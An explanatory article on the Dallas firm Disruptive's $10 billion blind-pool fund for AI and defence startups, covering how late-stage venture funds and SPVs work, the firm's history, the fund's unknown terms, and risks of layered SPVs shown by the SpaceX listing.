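# Disruptive's $10 billion fund for AI and defence startups

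## Disruptive and how late-stage investing works

On 27 October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Disruptive, a Dallas investment firm with about 30 staff, had closed a $10 billion fund for AI, defence and software companies. The firm plans to invest about $1 billion in each of about ten companies, according to Dina's *Dallas firm Disruptive closes $10bn fund to back AI and defence startups* (2026).

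### One pension fund, one startup

Suppose a pension fund wants to own part of a startup that makes warehouse robots. The startup has sold robots for eight years, investors value it in the billions, and its owners expect to sell it or list it on a stock exchange soon. Investors call a business like this a late-stage company. Its shares do not trade on an exchange yet, so the pension fund cannot buy them through a broker and goes to a venture firm instead.

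If a venture firm is raising a $1 billion fund and a pension fund promises $100 million of it, that promise is called a commitment. Little or no cash moves on the day of signing, but the pension fund has to pay when the firm asks, usually in instalments as the firm finds companies to invest in. A firm that has "closed" a fund has finished collecting commitments, but may have little of the money in the bank. The pension fund is now a limited partner, which means it supplies money but does not choose the investments. If it signed before knowing which companies the firm would invest in, the fund is a blind pool. At $1 billion, the fund is also a megafund, a very large venture fund. The data firm PitchBook sets the threshold at $500 million, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 noted in *Disruptive拟为新基金募集最高100亿美元 已获约75亿美元出资承诺* (2026).

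The robot maker now raises $500 million at a "post-money" valuation of $5 billion, which includes the new cash. Without that cash, the company is valued at $4.5 billion. The manager buys $200 million of the new shares, giving the fund 4% of the company. The pension fund supplied a tenth of the fund, so $20 million of this is its money. These are primary shares, which means the robot maker issues them and keeps the money, perhaps to build a factory. The manager could instead have bought secondary shares from early employees who wanted to cash out. The fund would own the same 4%, but the money would have gone to the employees rather than the robot maker.

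Four years later the robot maker lists on a stock exchange at $15 billion and the manager sells, which is called the exit. If the company has issued no more shares in the meantime, the 4% stake sells for $600 million, three times what the fund paid (a 3x multiple). The pension fund does not receive all of its $60 million share. *The SEC should protect investors, not private funds*, in The Business Times, describes a manager's standard charges as 2% of the fund's assets each year and 20% of the gains, which is known as the carry. The carry on the pension fund's $40 million profit is $8 million, which leaves $52 million.

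The manager collects the 2% management fee whether or not the investments do well. Many managers charge it on the full commitment, which here means $2 million a year, or $8 million over the four years. The robots took up a fifth of the commitment, so their share of the fee is $1.6 million. The pension fund has therefore paid $21.6 million and received $52 million, a multiple of about 2.4x. The multiple a venture firm advertises may be calculated before or after fees, so it is worth checking which.

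If the robot maker had stayed private and raised more money at a $15 billion valuation, the 3x return would exist only on paper, and the pension fund would have no cash from it to pay pensions. Many limited partners have large paper gains but have received little cash back over the past decade, according to Newcomer's *Anthropic's Pending IPO Has Silicon Valley on the Edge of Its Seat*.

Instead of using a fund, the manager could have set up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a legal entity that pools investors' money for one investment, and offered the pension fund a stake in the robot maker through it. The pension fund would then know the company and the price before paying anything, and could decline. However, it might pay more carry. Suppose the manager also put $20 million of the pension fund's money into a drone company that failed. If a fund calculates carry on the whole pool, the drone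 loss cancels half the robot gain and the carry drops from $8 million to $4 million. With two separate SPVs, the pension fund pays the full $8 million on the robots despite its loss on the drones.

### The firm since 2012

Disruptive worked through SPVs for its first 14 years. Alex Davis, a grandson of the late oil billionaire Marvin Davis, founded it in 2012, and early on it seems to have been as much a broker as an investor. Dealroom's *Disruptive Technology Advisers*, a directory entry, still lists the firm in Los Angeles and calls it a merchant bank, which arranges financing for companies and may invest alongside. Teaser Club's *Disruptive* also calls it a merchant bank and mentions placements of debt and structured products as well as shares.

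The Los Angeles address probably predates Davis's move to Texas during the pandemic. He told Brunswick Review for its profile *Disruptive Quietly* (2026) that he went first to Austin, which he thought better suited to early-stage investing, and then to Dallas. It is less clear when the firm moved. Fortune (2025) still called it Austin-based on 30 December 2025, and a few months later Davis gave the interview for the profile in an office overlooking Uptown Dallas.

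On 5 September 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of investment advisers, censured Disruptive's advisory arm and fined it $225,000. Much of the detail on the firm's first decade comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Disruptive Technology Advisers LLC* (2023), which names 38 private funds that the firm advised, the oldest since June 2013. The firm took on 28 of them between 2019 and 2021. In March 2023 it reported about $1.06 billion under management, all of it in pooled vehicles.

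The offence concerned custody. An adviser that controls its clients' securities must normally keep them with a qualified custodian, such as a bank. Certain privately issued shares are exempt, but only if the adviser has each fund audited every year and sends the accounts to investors on time. Disruptive relied on this exemption without meeting its terms. It failed to get audits for 19 funds in 2019 and 25 in 2020, and in 2021 it had 29 funds audited but sent out the accounts late. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC did not accuse it of losing or taking anyone's money. The case illustrates the administrative work involved in deal-by-deal investing, since every new vehicle needs its own audit.

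The firm was small until very recently. CapEdge counted 19 employees in April 2024, and at the end of that year the firm and its affiliates managed about $849 million, according to Unbiased's *Disruptive Technology Advisers LLC*. FINTRX's *Disruptive Technology Advisers LLC*, an undated listing, gives $7.7 billion and must be later because it shows the Dallas address. In May 2026 Disruptive (2026) announced that it expected to soon reach about $10 billion in "assets under advisement". This looser measure includes anything the firm advises on or oversees and relies on the firm's own projections. The headcount of about 30 is also approximate, since F4 Fund's *Disruptive*, a profile from October 2026, gives about 43.

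### What it has owned

The firm is best known for backing Groq, an AI chipmaker that struck a $20 billion deal with Nvidia in late 2025, but it had invested in other well-known companies well before that. HedgeCo, a data and news site for fund investors, divides the main ones into active and earlier holdings in *Disruptive Raised $10 Billion for Its First Blind-Pool Fund* (2026). The listing dates below come from F4 Fund.

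| Company | Business | Disruptive's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Music streaming | Earlier holding; company listed April 2018 |
| Palantir | Data analysis | Earlier holding; company listed September 2020 |
| Airbnb | Short-term rentals | Earlier holding; company listed December 2020 |
| Databricks | Business data and AI | Active |
| ElevenLabs | AI voice generation | Active |
| Shield AI | Defence drones | Active |
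| Groq | AI chips and cloud computing | Active |
| Reflection AI | Open AI models | Active |
| Helsing | Defence AI | Active |
| Stripe | Payments | Among holdings "past and present" in May 2026 |
| Slack | Workplace messaging | Among past investments in the Brunswick Review profile |

A stock market listing allows an investor to sell but does not prove that it did. Some indirect evidence suggests that Disruptive no longer holds much of its listed stock. US rules require a manager with more than $100 million of listed shares to report them every quarter. The reports in PortfolioSavvy's *Disruptive Technology Advisers LLC SEC EDGAR Filings (CIK 0001828550)* begin in February 2021, shortly after the Palantir and Airbnb listings, and stop in November 2022. Disruptive may have sold the shares or passed them on to its own investors. Their total value may also have fallen below the threshold, because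 2022 was a bad year for technology stocks.

Disruptive says it buys only into companies "at or near public scale", which would make nearly all of these late investments. The companies' ages are consistent with that. Palantir was ten years old in June 2013, when Disruptive began advising the oldest vehicle on the SEC's list; Spotify was seven and Airbnb nearly five. The evidence for Shield AI is firmer. Startups letter their funding rounds in order, and Teaser Club lists Disruptive as an investor in the drone maker's Series E, a late round, in 2022.

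The same directory lists the firm as an investor in a Series A round that year for General Radar, a young radar company. Two of the vehicles on the SEC's list, from 2016 and 2018, have "Biotechnology" in their names. So Disruptive has at times invested outside large, late-stage technology companies, though probably in small amounts.

### The rules Davis described in early 2026

Davis described how he worked in the Brunswick Review profile, which appeared a few months after the Groq deal. He made perhaps six investments a year, sometimes fewer. He raised the money for each one separately from sovereign wealth funds, rich individuals, hedge funds and family offices, and any of them could decline a deal. He did not raise blind pools, charge management fees, take board seats or take pitch meetings. He followed about 20 companies at a time, often for years before investing.

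Davis does without management fees because he thinks they push managers to keep buying. He argued that funds that rely on yearly fees do so many deals that they fill up with investments he would grade A-minus or B. Without those fees, he could wait for an A-plus, and turn down even that if the timing was wrong. He also complained that board meetings mostly review past events and that nobody can help a founder much by meeting once a quarter, so he preferred to talk by phone.

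This arrangement appeals to founders because they get a very large cheque from an investor with no vote on the board. It is riskier for Disruptive's own investors, because if a company gets into trouble, a shareholder without a board seat has to rely mainly on its friendship with the founder, along with any rights written into the deal.

All this comes from a profile in Brunswick Review, which was hardly a disinterested source. The magazine belongs to Brunswick Group, a firm that advises companies on communications, and the profile's author, Edward Stephens, is a Brunswick director in Dallas. In May 2026 Disruptive hired Ash Spiegelberg, the global co-head of Brunswick's technology, media and telecommunications practice, as its chief strategy officer, and one of the press contacts that Disruptive (2026) gave for the announcement was an address at Brunswick. It is not clear whether Brunswick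 already worked for Disruptive when the profile came out. The two people quoted praising Davis run companies he has backed.

Some of the rules can be checked against regulatory papers, which support "no management fees" the least. The *Client Relationship Summary* (2025) from Disruptive Securities, the firm's brokerage arm, tells investors to expect a placement fee for being brought into the deal, carry and, "in certain instances", an advisory fee. The advisory fee looks much like a temporary management fee. According to TrueAdvisor's *Disruptive Technology Advisers LLC*, the firm charges it in certain funds for one year, on commitments it has not yet returned, and collects it quarterly in advance. Davis's claim therefore probably means that investors do not pay 2% every year, though they can still pay fees before he makes them a profit.

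The brokerage arm also disclosed that staff who bring in investors can earn 20% of the net placement fees, advisory fees and carry those investors generate. It acknowledged that this gives the firm and its staff a reason to encourage more deals. Davis complained that ordinary funds' fees reward activity, and a charge on each new placement has some of the same effect.

The figure of six investments a year is harder to test. Disruptive added 28 vehicles from 2019 to 2021, more than nine a year, but two vehicles can buy shares in the same company, and Davis was describing his practice in 2026.

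Disruptive dropped these rules within the year. In the May announcement, it repeated that it did not raise blind pools or charge management fees. In July, it left out that statement when it announced a new finance chief, Joy Royal, from the large investment manager Oaktree (Disruptive, 2026). By early October, investors had committed about $7.5 billion to a blind pool.

### The defence vehicle of 2023

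HedgeCo describes the new fund as technically Disruptive's first blind pool, which may puzzle anyone who remembers that the firm announced a "fund" three years earlier. On 3 October 2023, four weeks after the SEC penalty, it closed what it called its first mid-stage defence fund. According to Disruptive's *Investing in the Future of National Security* (2023), this held five investments:

- Onsights, whose software sorts and labels large amounts of unstructured data, for instance to track terrorists
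- General Radar, which makes cheaper, sharper radars
- ZeroEyes, whose AI looks for weapons in security camera footage
- Shift5, which collects and analyses the data that vehicles and other military equipment produce on board
- a company, unnamed in the announcement, that monitors the condition of large physical assets for infrastructure operators

Disruptive was looking for companies that could get from a pilot project or a first purchase to a "program of record", a programme with its own line in the Pentagon's budget. Many defence startups win a trial contract but never get that far, so investing in them is riskier than buying shares in Airbnb a few years before it listed. Disruptive also raised very little money for these investments. The fundraising notices that AUM13F collects show $24.4 million for Disruptive Defense Technology Fund LLC and $7.1 million for a separate entity, Defense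 Technology SPV 2022. The 2026 fund is about 400 times the size of the larger of these.

Investors in a blind pool commit before they know what the fund will buy. Disruptive had assembled the earlier fund's five companies over the two years before it closed, and presented them as an existing portfolio. That fund therefore worked more like an SPV holding five companies instead of one, so the 2026 fund can still be described as the firm's first blind pool.

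## What is known about the $10 billion fund

Reporters, not Disruptive, first disclosed the fund. According to HedgeCo, The Wall Street Journal reported in early October 2026 that the firm had at least $7.5 billion in commitments. On 7 October, 金融界 carried what looks like the same story, attributing the figures to people familiar with the matter and adding that Disruptive wanted to raise up to $10 billion. Bloomberg reported on 27 October that the fund had closed, and Axios and TechCrunch also covered the close.

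Disruptive was still saying publicly on 7 May that it did not raise blind pools. Firms often need a year or more to raise a first fund, so either Disruptive was unusually quick or it was already talking to investors in May. It collected the last $2.5 billion or so in about three weeks. Large institutions can take months to approve a commitment, so the firm had probably lined up much of this money before the Journal's story appeared.

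Davis spoke to Bloomberg and Axios about the fund, which suggests that the main figures came from the firm or had its approval. A regulatory filing would be better evidence. Most US private funds rely on an exemption that requires them to send the SEC a short notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first binding commitment. The notice gives the amount raised so far and the number of investors. Defense Daily's *U.S. Innovation Technology Fund Lists More Than $1.5 Billion Raised* used an SEC filing, apparently a Form D, to report the size of another fund that invests in defence startups. If Disruptive's fund relies on the same exemption, its notice was due by mid-November at the latest. It is unclear whether the firm has filed one.

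### How Disruptive plans to spend it

Disruptive plans to make its roughly ten investments over two years, according to 金融界. That is about one every ten weeks, or $5 billion a year. A limited partner that committed $500 million would contribute about $50 million to each investment.

Davis was already investing at this pace, making up to six investments a year, but the amounts are much larger. Disruptive put nearly $350 million into Groq in September 2025, according to Brunswick Review. The new fund's typical investment would be about three times that, and more than the firm's total assets under management at the end of 2024.

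Two years is also short, since venture funds commonly choose their investments over three to five years, which spreads their purchases across good and bad markets. If AI valuations fell sharply in 2029, Disruptive would already have invested the whole fund at the earlier, higher prices, while a slower fund would still have cash to buy at the lower ones. The argument for investing quickly is that late-stage companies may list on a stock exchange before a slower fund can invest in them. The fund's contract may allow more time than the two years in the October report.

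Most of the money will go into new funding rounds and some will buy shares from existing investors, Dina wrote, citing Bloomberg. The reports do not give the proportions, which matter a lot to the companies. If the fund spent $7 billion on newly issued shares, the companies would have that money for chips, factories or staff, and the other $3 billion would go to earlier shareholders. Those shareholders might accept less than the last round's price because they want cash, but they might also be selling because they know the company is in trouble.

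In its May announcement, Disruptive said it also invested through "structured" transactions, which come with extra terms such as a fixed interest payment or a right to be repaid before other shareholders. The reports do not mention whether the new fund will use such transactions. The extra terms could make a $1 billion investment considerably safer than buying ordinary shares, usually in exchange for a higher price or a smaller share of the gains.

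The accounts differ slightly on which industries the fund will target. Dina lists AI, defence and software. WBAP's *Dallas Investment Firm Launches $10 Billion Tech Fund With Focus On AI* (2026) lists AI, computing infrastructure and defence technology, and HedgeCo gives the same three as examples of "capital-intensive areas". The difference is probably one of emphasis, since in the Brunswick Review profile Davis had named AI infrastructure, defence technology and enterprise software as his interests. None of the reports gives a breakdown of the fund by industry.

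The size of Disruptive's investments limits its choice of companies more than its list of industries does. Dina mentions two funding rounds from around the time the fund closed. Bedrock Robotics had just raised $600 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. A $1 billion investment would have exceeded the whole round and amounted to almost a quarter of the company, a very large stake for an investor that avoids board seats. OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, at which $1 billion buys 0.08%. To invest $1 billion and own no more than 10%, Disruptive needs companies worth at least $10 billion.

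### Ten companies or more, $1 billion or less

Some reports describe ten investments of $1 billion each, while others give a minimum number of investments and a maximum size. UA.News' *Disruptive raises $10 billion to invest in at least 10 companies* repeats TechCrunch's version, while *Disruptive raises $10bn debut flagship fund to make billion-dollar bets* (Didymus, 2026) is closer to Bloomberg's.

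| Account | Based on | Number of companies | Size of each investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 金融界, 7 October | People familiar with the matter | About 10 | Not given |
| Dina, 27 October | Bloomberg | About 10 | Around $1 billion |
| HedgeCo, 28 October | TechCrunch and Axios | At least 10 | Up to $1 billion |
| UA.News | TechCrunch | At least 10 | Up to $1 billion |
| Didymus, 28 October | Not clear | "Just 10" | "Billion-dollar bets" |

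The TechCrunch version is more likely to be literally true, because ten investments of exactly $1 billion would use up all the money investors committed. A fund normally uses some of that money to pay its management fee, lawyers and auditors, and tends to keep some back for follow-on rounds, in which a company it has already invested in issues more shares.

Suppose the fund pays $1 billion for 5% of a company valued at $20 billion. A year later the company raises another $4 billion at a post-money valuation of $40 billion. The new shares make up a tenth of the company, so the fund's stake would shrink to 4.5%. To stay at 5%, the fund would have to buy 5% of the new shares, which costs $200 million. If all ten companies did the same, the fund would need $2 billion to maintain its stakes.

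The table below shows how much would be left for the first ten investments after fees, under different assumptions. The fees are hypothetical because Disruptive has not published its own. The calculations apply them to the full $10 billion for ten years, although many funds reduce the fee once they have finished investing.

| Yearly management fee | Kept for follow-on rounds | Left for first investments | Per company, if there are ten |
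|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | None | $9 billion | $900 million |
| 2% | None | $8 billion | $800 million |
| 2% | $2 billion | $6 billion | $600 million |

Disruptive may still be able to invest $1 billion in each company. Some funds may reinvest the proceeds of an early exit instead of paying them out. Disruptive could also put $700 million from the fund into a company and raise the other $300 million from limited partners who want a larger share of that deal. It has raised money for single deals for 14 years, although Dina's account suggests that the fund will replace this approach. "About $1 billion" is best read as a rough target.

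### The investors and the assets

Disruptive has not named the fund's limited partners. Dina writes that the firm's backers include sovereign wealth funds, endowments and universities, but this describes its investors in general and is only indirect evidence of who committed to this fund.

The description of Disruptive's investors has changed since the start of the year. The Brunswick Review profile did not mention endowments or universities among them. It also said that Disruptive had mostly limited new money to existing backers and their affiliates, and had not tried to widen its investor base in recent years. By May the firm described itself as "rapidly expanding its investor base". Endowments often prefer to choose a manager and let it pick the companies, partly because few have the staff to assess a $1 billion deal on short notice. A blind pool suits them better than a series of SPVs,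 so Disruptive may well have brought in new institutions to reach $10 billion.

According to Dina, the fund roughly doubles the assets that the firm manages. That would be correct if Disruptive had about $10 billion before. This figure likely comes from the May announcement, which was inconsistent about whether the firm had reached it. The summary said that Disruptive had grown to approximately $10 billion in assets under advisement, but the main text said that it expected to reach that amount soon. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Pro Rata* (2026) reported that the firm "now has" around $10 billion.

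The growth depends heavily on the starting figure. Adding $10 billion to the $7.7 billion in the undated FINTRX listing multiplies the total by 2.3, while adding it to the $849 million from late 2024 multiplies it by almost 13.

The SEC's rules count commitments towards the assets that an adviser reports, so Disruptive's official total should jump before it has bought much.

### The largest venture fund in Texas

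The Dallas Business Journal described the fund as the largest venture fund ever raised in Texas. HedgeCo and UA.News repeat this, but they got it from TechCrunch, which cited the Journal, so the claim has one source.

The claim is very likely correct. 8VC, an Austin firm and one of the best-known venture investors in Texas, raised $1.5 billion for a fund in July 2026. Disruptive's fund is more than six times as large, and would have been five times as large if fundraising had stopped at $7.5 billion.

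The word "venture" matters, however, because buyout firms, which usually buy whole companies, have raised more in Texas. Vista Equity Partners, also in Austin, closed a $16 billion fund in 2019. Disruptive falls between the two types of firm. It buys minority stakes, as venture firms do, but in large, established companies. Didymus calls it a growth equity investor, the usual name for this kind of business, and a strict list of venture funds might leave it out. "Raised in Texas" refers to where the manager is based. Much of the money may have come from abroad, since the firm's backers include sovereign wealth funds.

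### What Disruptive has not made public

Coverage of the fund's close does not include its fees or legal terms, which makes the fund hard to judge from outside. This is normal, since private funds rarely publish their contracts. HedgeCo says a fund of this kind brings standard governance, reporting and fee terms that single-deal vehicles often lack. That may be true of such funds in general, but the coverage does not confirm it for this one.

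The names of the limited partners matter most for the defence investments. The US government can review foreign investment in companies that make sensitive technology, and it is usually less concerned about a foreign limited partner that has no say in decisions and no access to technical information. Whether a sovereign wealth fund meets that description depends on its agreement with Disruptive. Founders may also care, since Davis told Bloomberg that startup bosses dislike SPVs that hide who is behind them. Some names may become public anyway, because public universities and pension funds in the US often have to disclose their investments.

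If Disruptive now charges the standard management fee of 2% on commitments, it will collect $200 million a year, or nearly $7 million for each of its 30 or so staff, before any investment makes a profit. At 0.5%, it would collect $50 million a year. The size of the fee would show how far Davis has moved from his view that yearly fees encourage managers to make mediocre deals.

Disruptive's carry, its share of the fund's profits, depends on both the percentage and whether losses are set against gains, which a blind pool does not guarantee. If five of the fund's $1 billion investments doubled and the other five failed completely, a 20% carry would be zero on the whole pool but $1 billion if Disruptive calculated it separately for each company. Many contracts that allow carry on each company require the manager to pay back the excess later. Some also prevent the manager from taking any carry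 until investors have earned a minimum return, often 8% a year.

Venture funds usually last about ten years, with possible extensions, but a fund that buys companies close to listing could end sooner. An investor who doubles their money in four years earns about 19% a year, compared with about 7% if it takes ten years. The end date also affects how long Disruptive can wait for a good price if the stock market is weak when a company wants to list.

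Many funds cap the share of commitments that can go into a single company, often between 10% and 20%. "Up to $1 billion" would match a 10% cap, but it may only describe what Disruptive intends to do. With a 20% cap, the firm could put $2 billion into one company by adding to its stake in later rounds. Without a cap, it could put in $4 billion and would lose 40% of the fund if that company failed.

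The new fund can buy secondary shares, so it could buy the stakes that Disruptive's SPVs hold in companies such as Databricks and Shield AI. Disruptive would then be acting for both the buyer and the seller. A high price would benefit the SPV's investors and earn Disruptive carry on their profit, but the new fund would have overpaid. Funds often handle this conflict by asking a committee of limited partners to approve such purchases. It is not known whether this fund has one.

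Davis handles many of the relationships with founders himself, so investors who cannot decline individual deals have a strong reason to want a "key person" clause. Fund contracts often include these clauses, which stop new investments if one or more named people leave.

Some of this may become clearer in 2027. Disruptive is a registered investment adviser, and Mondaq's *Important Dates And Reminders For Investment Advisers, Exempt Reporting Advisers* gives 31 March 2026 as the deadline for registered advisers whose financial year ends in December to update Form ADV, their main regulatory filing. On the same timetable, the next update is due at the end of March 2027. Advisers must report the size of each private fund, the number of investors and the share owned by non-US investors. An accompanying brochure describes the adviser's fees. Neither document has to name the limited partners.

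### Investments since the close

The October reports do not name any company that the fund has invested in or agreed to invest in. They also do not specify whether it started investing before the close, as funds often do once their first investors have signed. No investments by the fund have been reported since then.

That means little so far, because at one investment every ten weeks, counting from the close, the first would not be due until early January 2027. A startup that raises $1 billion will normally announce it and name its main investors, but a purchase of secondary shares can stay private for months. Even an announcement that names Disruptive may not show whether the money came from the new fund or from an SPV.

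## Why Disruptive stopped raising money deal by deal

Davis explained the switch to a blind pool in interviews with Bloomberg and Axios when the fund closed. According to Dina, he told Bloomberg that startup bosses had grown frustrated with SPVs because it is often unclear who is behind them. He argued that the best companies can now choose their investors, and that successful companies need bigger cheques because they stay private for longer. "We can't write small checks," he said.

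Davis described a different worry to Axios. Some small investors have bought into private companies through several layers of intermediaries, and when those companies list, the investors may discover that the intermediaries no longer exist. According to HedgeCo's *Disruptive Raised $10 Billion for Its First Blind-Pool Fund*, he did not want people to associate his firm with that part of the market.

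The point about hidden backers contrasts with what Davis told Brunswick Group's magazine at the start of the year. He said that raising money separately for each deal let him choose investors to suit the company, so that founders got people who could help them. He gives up that choice with a blind pool, and the backers are still not public, since Disruptive has not named the new fund's limited partners. But the list of investors now stays the same from deal to deal. A defence company that needs to know whether foreign governments are among its backers can check the fund's investors once, instead of checking a new group in every round as it would with SPVs.

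The need for large cheques is a better reason, mainly because they are hard to raise quickly deal by deal. Suppose a company offers Disruptive $1 billion of a funding round and wants an answer in two weeks. With an SPV, Davis has to call his investors, who may need longer to study the deal and can decline. If they promise only $700 million, he has to find the rest elsewhere or settle for a smaller stake. With a blind pool, he can sign first and ask for the money afterwards. Disruptive funded its Groq investment deal by deal, but raising $1 billion at a time that way would be much harder.

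### From the share register to the last buyer

To see why it matters when an intermediary disappears, suppose a dentist wants to invest in a rocket company that has not gone public yet. An SPV called Alder buys some shares from an early employee. The company approves the sale and adds Alder to its register of shareholders.

Alder's investors own units in Alder, not shares in the company. One investor is a second SPV, Birch, which has sold units in itself to a third, Cedar. The dentist pays $100,000 for units in Cedar. The register still shows only Alder, and the company may not know about Birch, Cedar or the dentist. According to Glen Anderson, who runs the brokerage Rainmaker Securities, such trades often do not need the company's approval, because the owner on its register does not change (Garfinkle, 2026, *As SpaceX goes public, a $100 billion shadow market faces a reckoning*).

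Each SPV can charge its own fees. The Wall Street Journal's *The Investors Whose SpaceX Shares Vanished Before They Could Cash In* puts typical fees at up to 5% for buying a stake and 20% or more of the profit. If all three vehicles charge 5% and 20%, Cedar keeps $5,000 of the dentist's money and pays $95,000 to Birch. Birch keeps $4,750 and Alder keeps about $4,500, which leaves about $85,700 to buy shares.

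The company then lists at three times the price Alder paid, which makes the shares worth about $257,200. Alder takes a fifth of the gain above the $90,250 it received from Birch and passes on about $223,800. Birch and Cedar each take a fifth of their gain in the same way, and the dentist ends up with about $178,400. The table shows how her result changes with the number of SPVs.

| SPVs between the dentist and the company | Spent on shares | Dentist receives if the shares triple |
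|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 | $95,000 | $248,000 |
| 2 | $90,250 | about $208,500 |
| 3 | about $85,700 | about $178,400 |
| 5 | about $77,400 | about $138,300 |

If the share price had not moved, she would have lost 14% with three SPVs and 23% with five.

The dentist could in principle find these fees in the paperwork. She would have more trouble spotting a markup, where a vehicle buys at one price and resells to its investors at a higher one. *Investor says pre-IPO fund hid markups on SpaceX, Stripe stakes* (Romero, 2026) describes a lawsuit filed on 1 September 2026 by a California investor with $3.3 million in SpaceX, Stripe and other unlisted companies. He alleges that a New Jersey fund hid markups from him and locked him out of his account as he was trying to check what he owned.

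Her ownership can fail at several points:

- The company may never have approved Alder's purchase and may refuse to recognise it. Everyone below Alder then has, at best, a claim to get their money back.
- Alder may not own shares at all. It may have a forward contract, in which the employee takes the money now and promises to hand over the shares after the listing. The employee could break the promise or go bankrupt.
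- Birch may sell its units in Alder too early, or shut down. The dentist has no contract with Alder, so she cannot simply ask it for her shares.
- Cedar may never have bought anything.

Davis worried about vehicles like Birch. The dentist would find it hard to detect any of these problems in advance, and even people who know the industry well find it hard. Bhatia, a former chief executive of the space company Axiom Space who bought SpaceX exposure, said in BNN Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO leaves some private share buyers unsure what they own* (2026) that he had no way to know whether someone had duped him. Mitchell Littman, a lawyer who advises SPV managers, said in the same report that buyers rely on the reputations of the people they deal with.

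When Disruptive led Groq's 2025 funding round, it was in a much better position than Birch or Cedar because an investor that buys new shares directly from the company does not depend on earlier intermediaries. Its clients' position was more like that of Alder's investors than the dentist's. However, a client could have promised part of its gains to somebody else, and a chain of such promises could have formed beneath Disruptive's vehicle without the firm knowing.

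### Share sales that companies do not recognise

OpenAI and Anthropic have warned that some people who think they own a stake in either company may own nothing. OpenAI (2025) stated in July that nobody can transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent. It said firms were selling unauthorised exposure in ways that included SPVs, forward contracts and tokenised interests, which are digital tokens that represent a claim on shares. A sale that breaks these restrictions is void and would have no economic value to the buyer. OpenAI accepted that not every offer is a problem.

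Anthropic (2026) went further in a notice first published in February. The company requires board approval for every transfer of its stock and does not permit SPVs to acquire any. It told readers to assume that any offer to invest in the company, even indirectly, is invalid.

By May, Anthropic's notice named eight trading platforms, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Two of the best known, Forge and Hiive, replied that they only handle transfers the company has approved. Quartz (2026) reported that Sydecar, which does administrative work for SPVs, said the people running each deal must confirm they have the necessary consents, while Unicorns Exchange described itself as a matchmaking service whose users have to assess deals themselves. A later version of the notice names only Unicorns Exchange, but Anthropic says that removing a firm does not mean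 it approves of that firm's investments.

These rules are stricter on paper than in practice. Axios reported that most startups require board approval for sales of common stock, the kind employees usually hold, and that restrictions on investors' preferred stock become more frequent once a company is worth $10 billion or more. Under Delaware law, which governs many US startups, a restriction added after somebody has bought shares applies to that holder only if they agree to it. An SPV can also sign a contract for the gains on an authorised holder's shares without buying them, which is hard for the company to detect. Axios doubted that Anthropic would do much to enforce its rules, because the legal work could delay its listing.

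Established investors also still appear to use SPVs to invest in Anthropic. Newcomer's *AI Mania Pushes the VC Megafund Model to Its Limits* reports that venture firms needed so much money for Anthropic's funding rounds that some marketed SPVs widely. Those SPVs may have put money into the venture firms' own funds instead of buying Anthropic's shares, or Anthropic may have made exceptions for firms it trusts.

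Even so, a firm that invests only through SPVs has a problem if the most valuable AI companies refuse them. Disruptive would have had to ask for an exception, whereas a large fund can be registered as a shareholder under its own name. This may be the most practical version of Davis's argument about founders. It cannot fully explain the timing, though, because both notices were already public in May 2026, when Disruptive was still presenting deal-by-deal investing as an advantage.

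### SPV holders in the SpaceX listing

SpaceX's listing on 12 June 2026, at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, was the first big test of layered SPVs. Bankers estimated that at least a thousand SPVs held some kind of claim on the company's shares, The Wall Street Journal reported. Some were stacked four or five deep, and some of their investors did not know how many shares they would get, if any, according to TechCrunch's *SpaceX SPV investors won’t know their true holdings until post-IPO lock-ups lift* (2026). Nearly a dozen SPV managers and investors told TechCrunch that people in the lower layers might receive fewer shares than they expected, according to AI Directory's summary of the same report.

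Part of the delay was normal. Existing shareholders usually agree to a lock-up, a period after the listing in which they cannot sell. According to Morningstar, SpaceX released its shares in stages: 7% at a time after 70, 90, 105, 120 and 135 days, another 28% after the third-quarter results, and the remainder after 180 days, which is around 9 December. Elon Musk and certain large investors agreed to wait 366 days, so an SPV that depends on one of them may have nothing to pass on until June 2027. In a chain of SPVs, each one also has to wait for the one above it before it can work out its fees and pay its investors.

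Ram Rupireddy, a data engineer in Virginia, had a worse experience, which The Wall Street Journal reconstructed from his documents. In late 2020 he paid $17,250 for a stake in a SpaceX vehicle run by Late Stage Management, a New Jersey firm that had no direct access to the shares. An investor had put SpaceX stock into an SPV, and a Bahamas firm called Capital Truth had bought part of that SPV. Capital Truth then appears to have repackaged its interest and sold it to Late Stage. Rupireddy said he did not understand how far he was from the actual shares.

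In May 2026 his online account still showed a holding equivalent to 2,500 shares, which he valued at more than $300,000 at the listing price. Shortly after SpaceX listed, he could not log in. When the site came back, it showed that Late Stage had sold his holding on 31 December 2024, when it was worth $45,450. That sale would have returned 2.6 times his money, but he had expected more than 17 times. His tax document for 2025 had still listed the investment, a year after the supposed sale.

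Rupireddy believes more than 100 other people are in a similar position. Late Stage did not answer the Journal's questions, and the property manager at its New Jersey address told a reporter the company had moved out three years earlier. That is quite close to what Davis described. One investor said an SEC lawyer had called him in July to ask about Late Stage, with an FBI agent on the line. The SEC would not say whether it was investigating.

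Other cases are more straightforward. Federal prosecutors charged Giovanni Pennetta with selling millions of dollars' worth of non-existent shares in Anduril, a defence company. Garfinkle wrote that he had pitched them with a slideshow and that officers caught him at JFK Airport as he tried to leave the country. She also mentioned rumours that the SEC was looking at the market, but expected any new rules to come slowly. Most of the public warnings so far have come from the companies whose shares are in demand.

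Nobody knows how common such failures are. There is no official count of SPVs, and estimates of the whole US market in second-hand startup shares for 2025 range from $62.5 billion to $120.9 billion. SPVs accounted for more of these sales than direct purchases did in the first part of 2026, according to Newcomer's *The Abrupt Fall of Situational Awareness*. Many of the SpaceX vehicles may pay out as promised. The victims known so far are individuals who bought through little-known firms, while Disruptive's clients are mostly large institutions and rich families. So the SpaceX listing supports Davis's concern about the market's reputation, but does not show that his own investors were in danger.

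### What each arrangement costs investors

A pooled fund also has an advantage in how much investors pay, which Davis does not seem to have stressed. Suppose investors put $100 million into each of two companies and the manager's carry is 20%. One investment returns $300 million and the other returns nothing.

| | Two separate SPVs | One fund that nets losses |
|---|---|---|
| Money invested | $200 million | $200 million |
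| Money returned before carry | $300 million | $300 million |
| Profit on which the manager takes carry | $200 million | $100 million |
| Carry at 20% | $40 million | $20 million |
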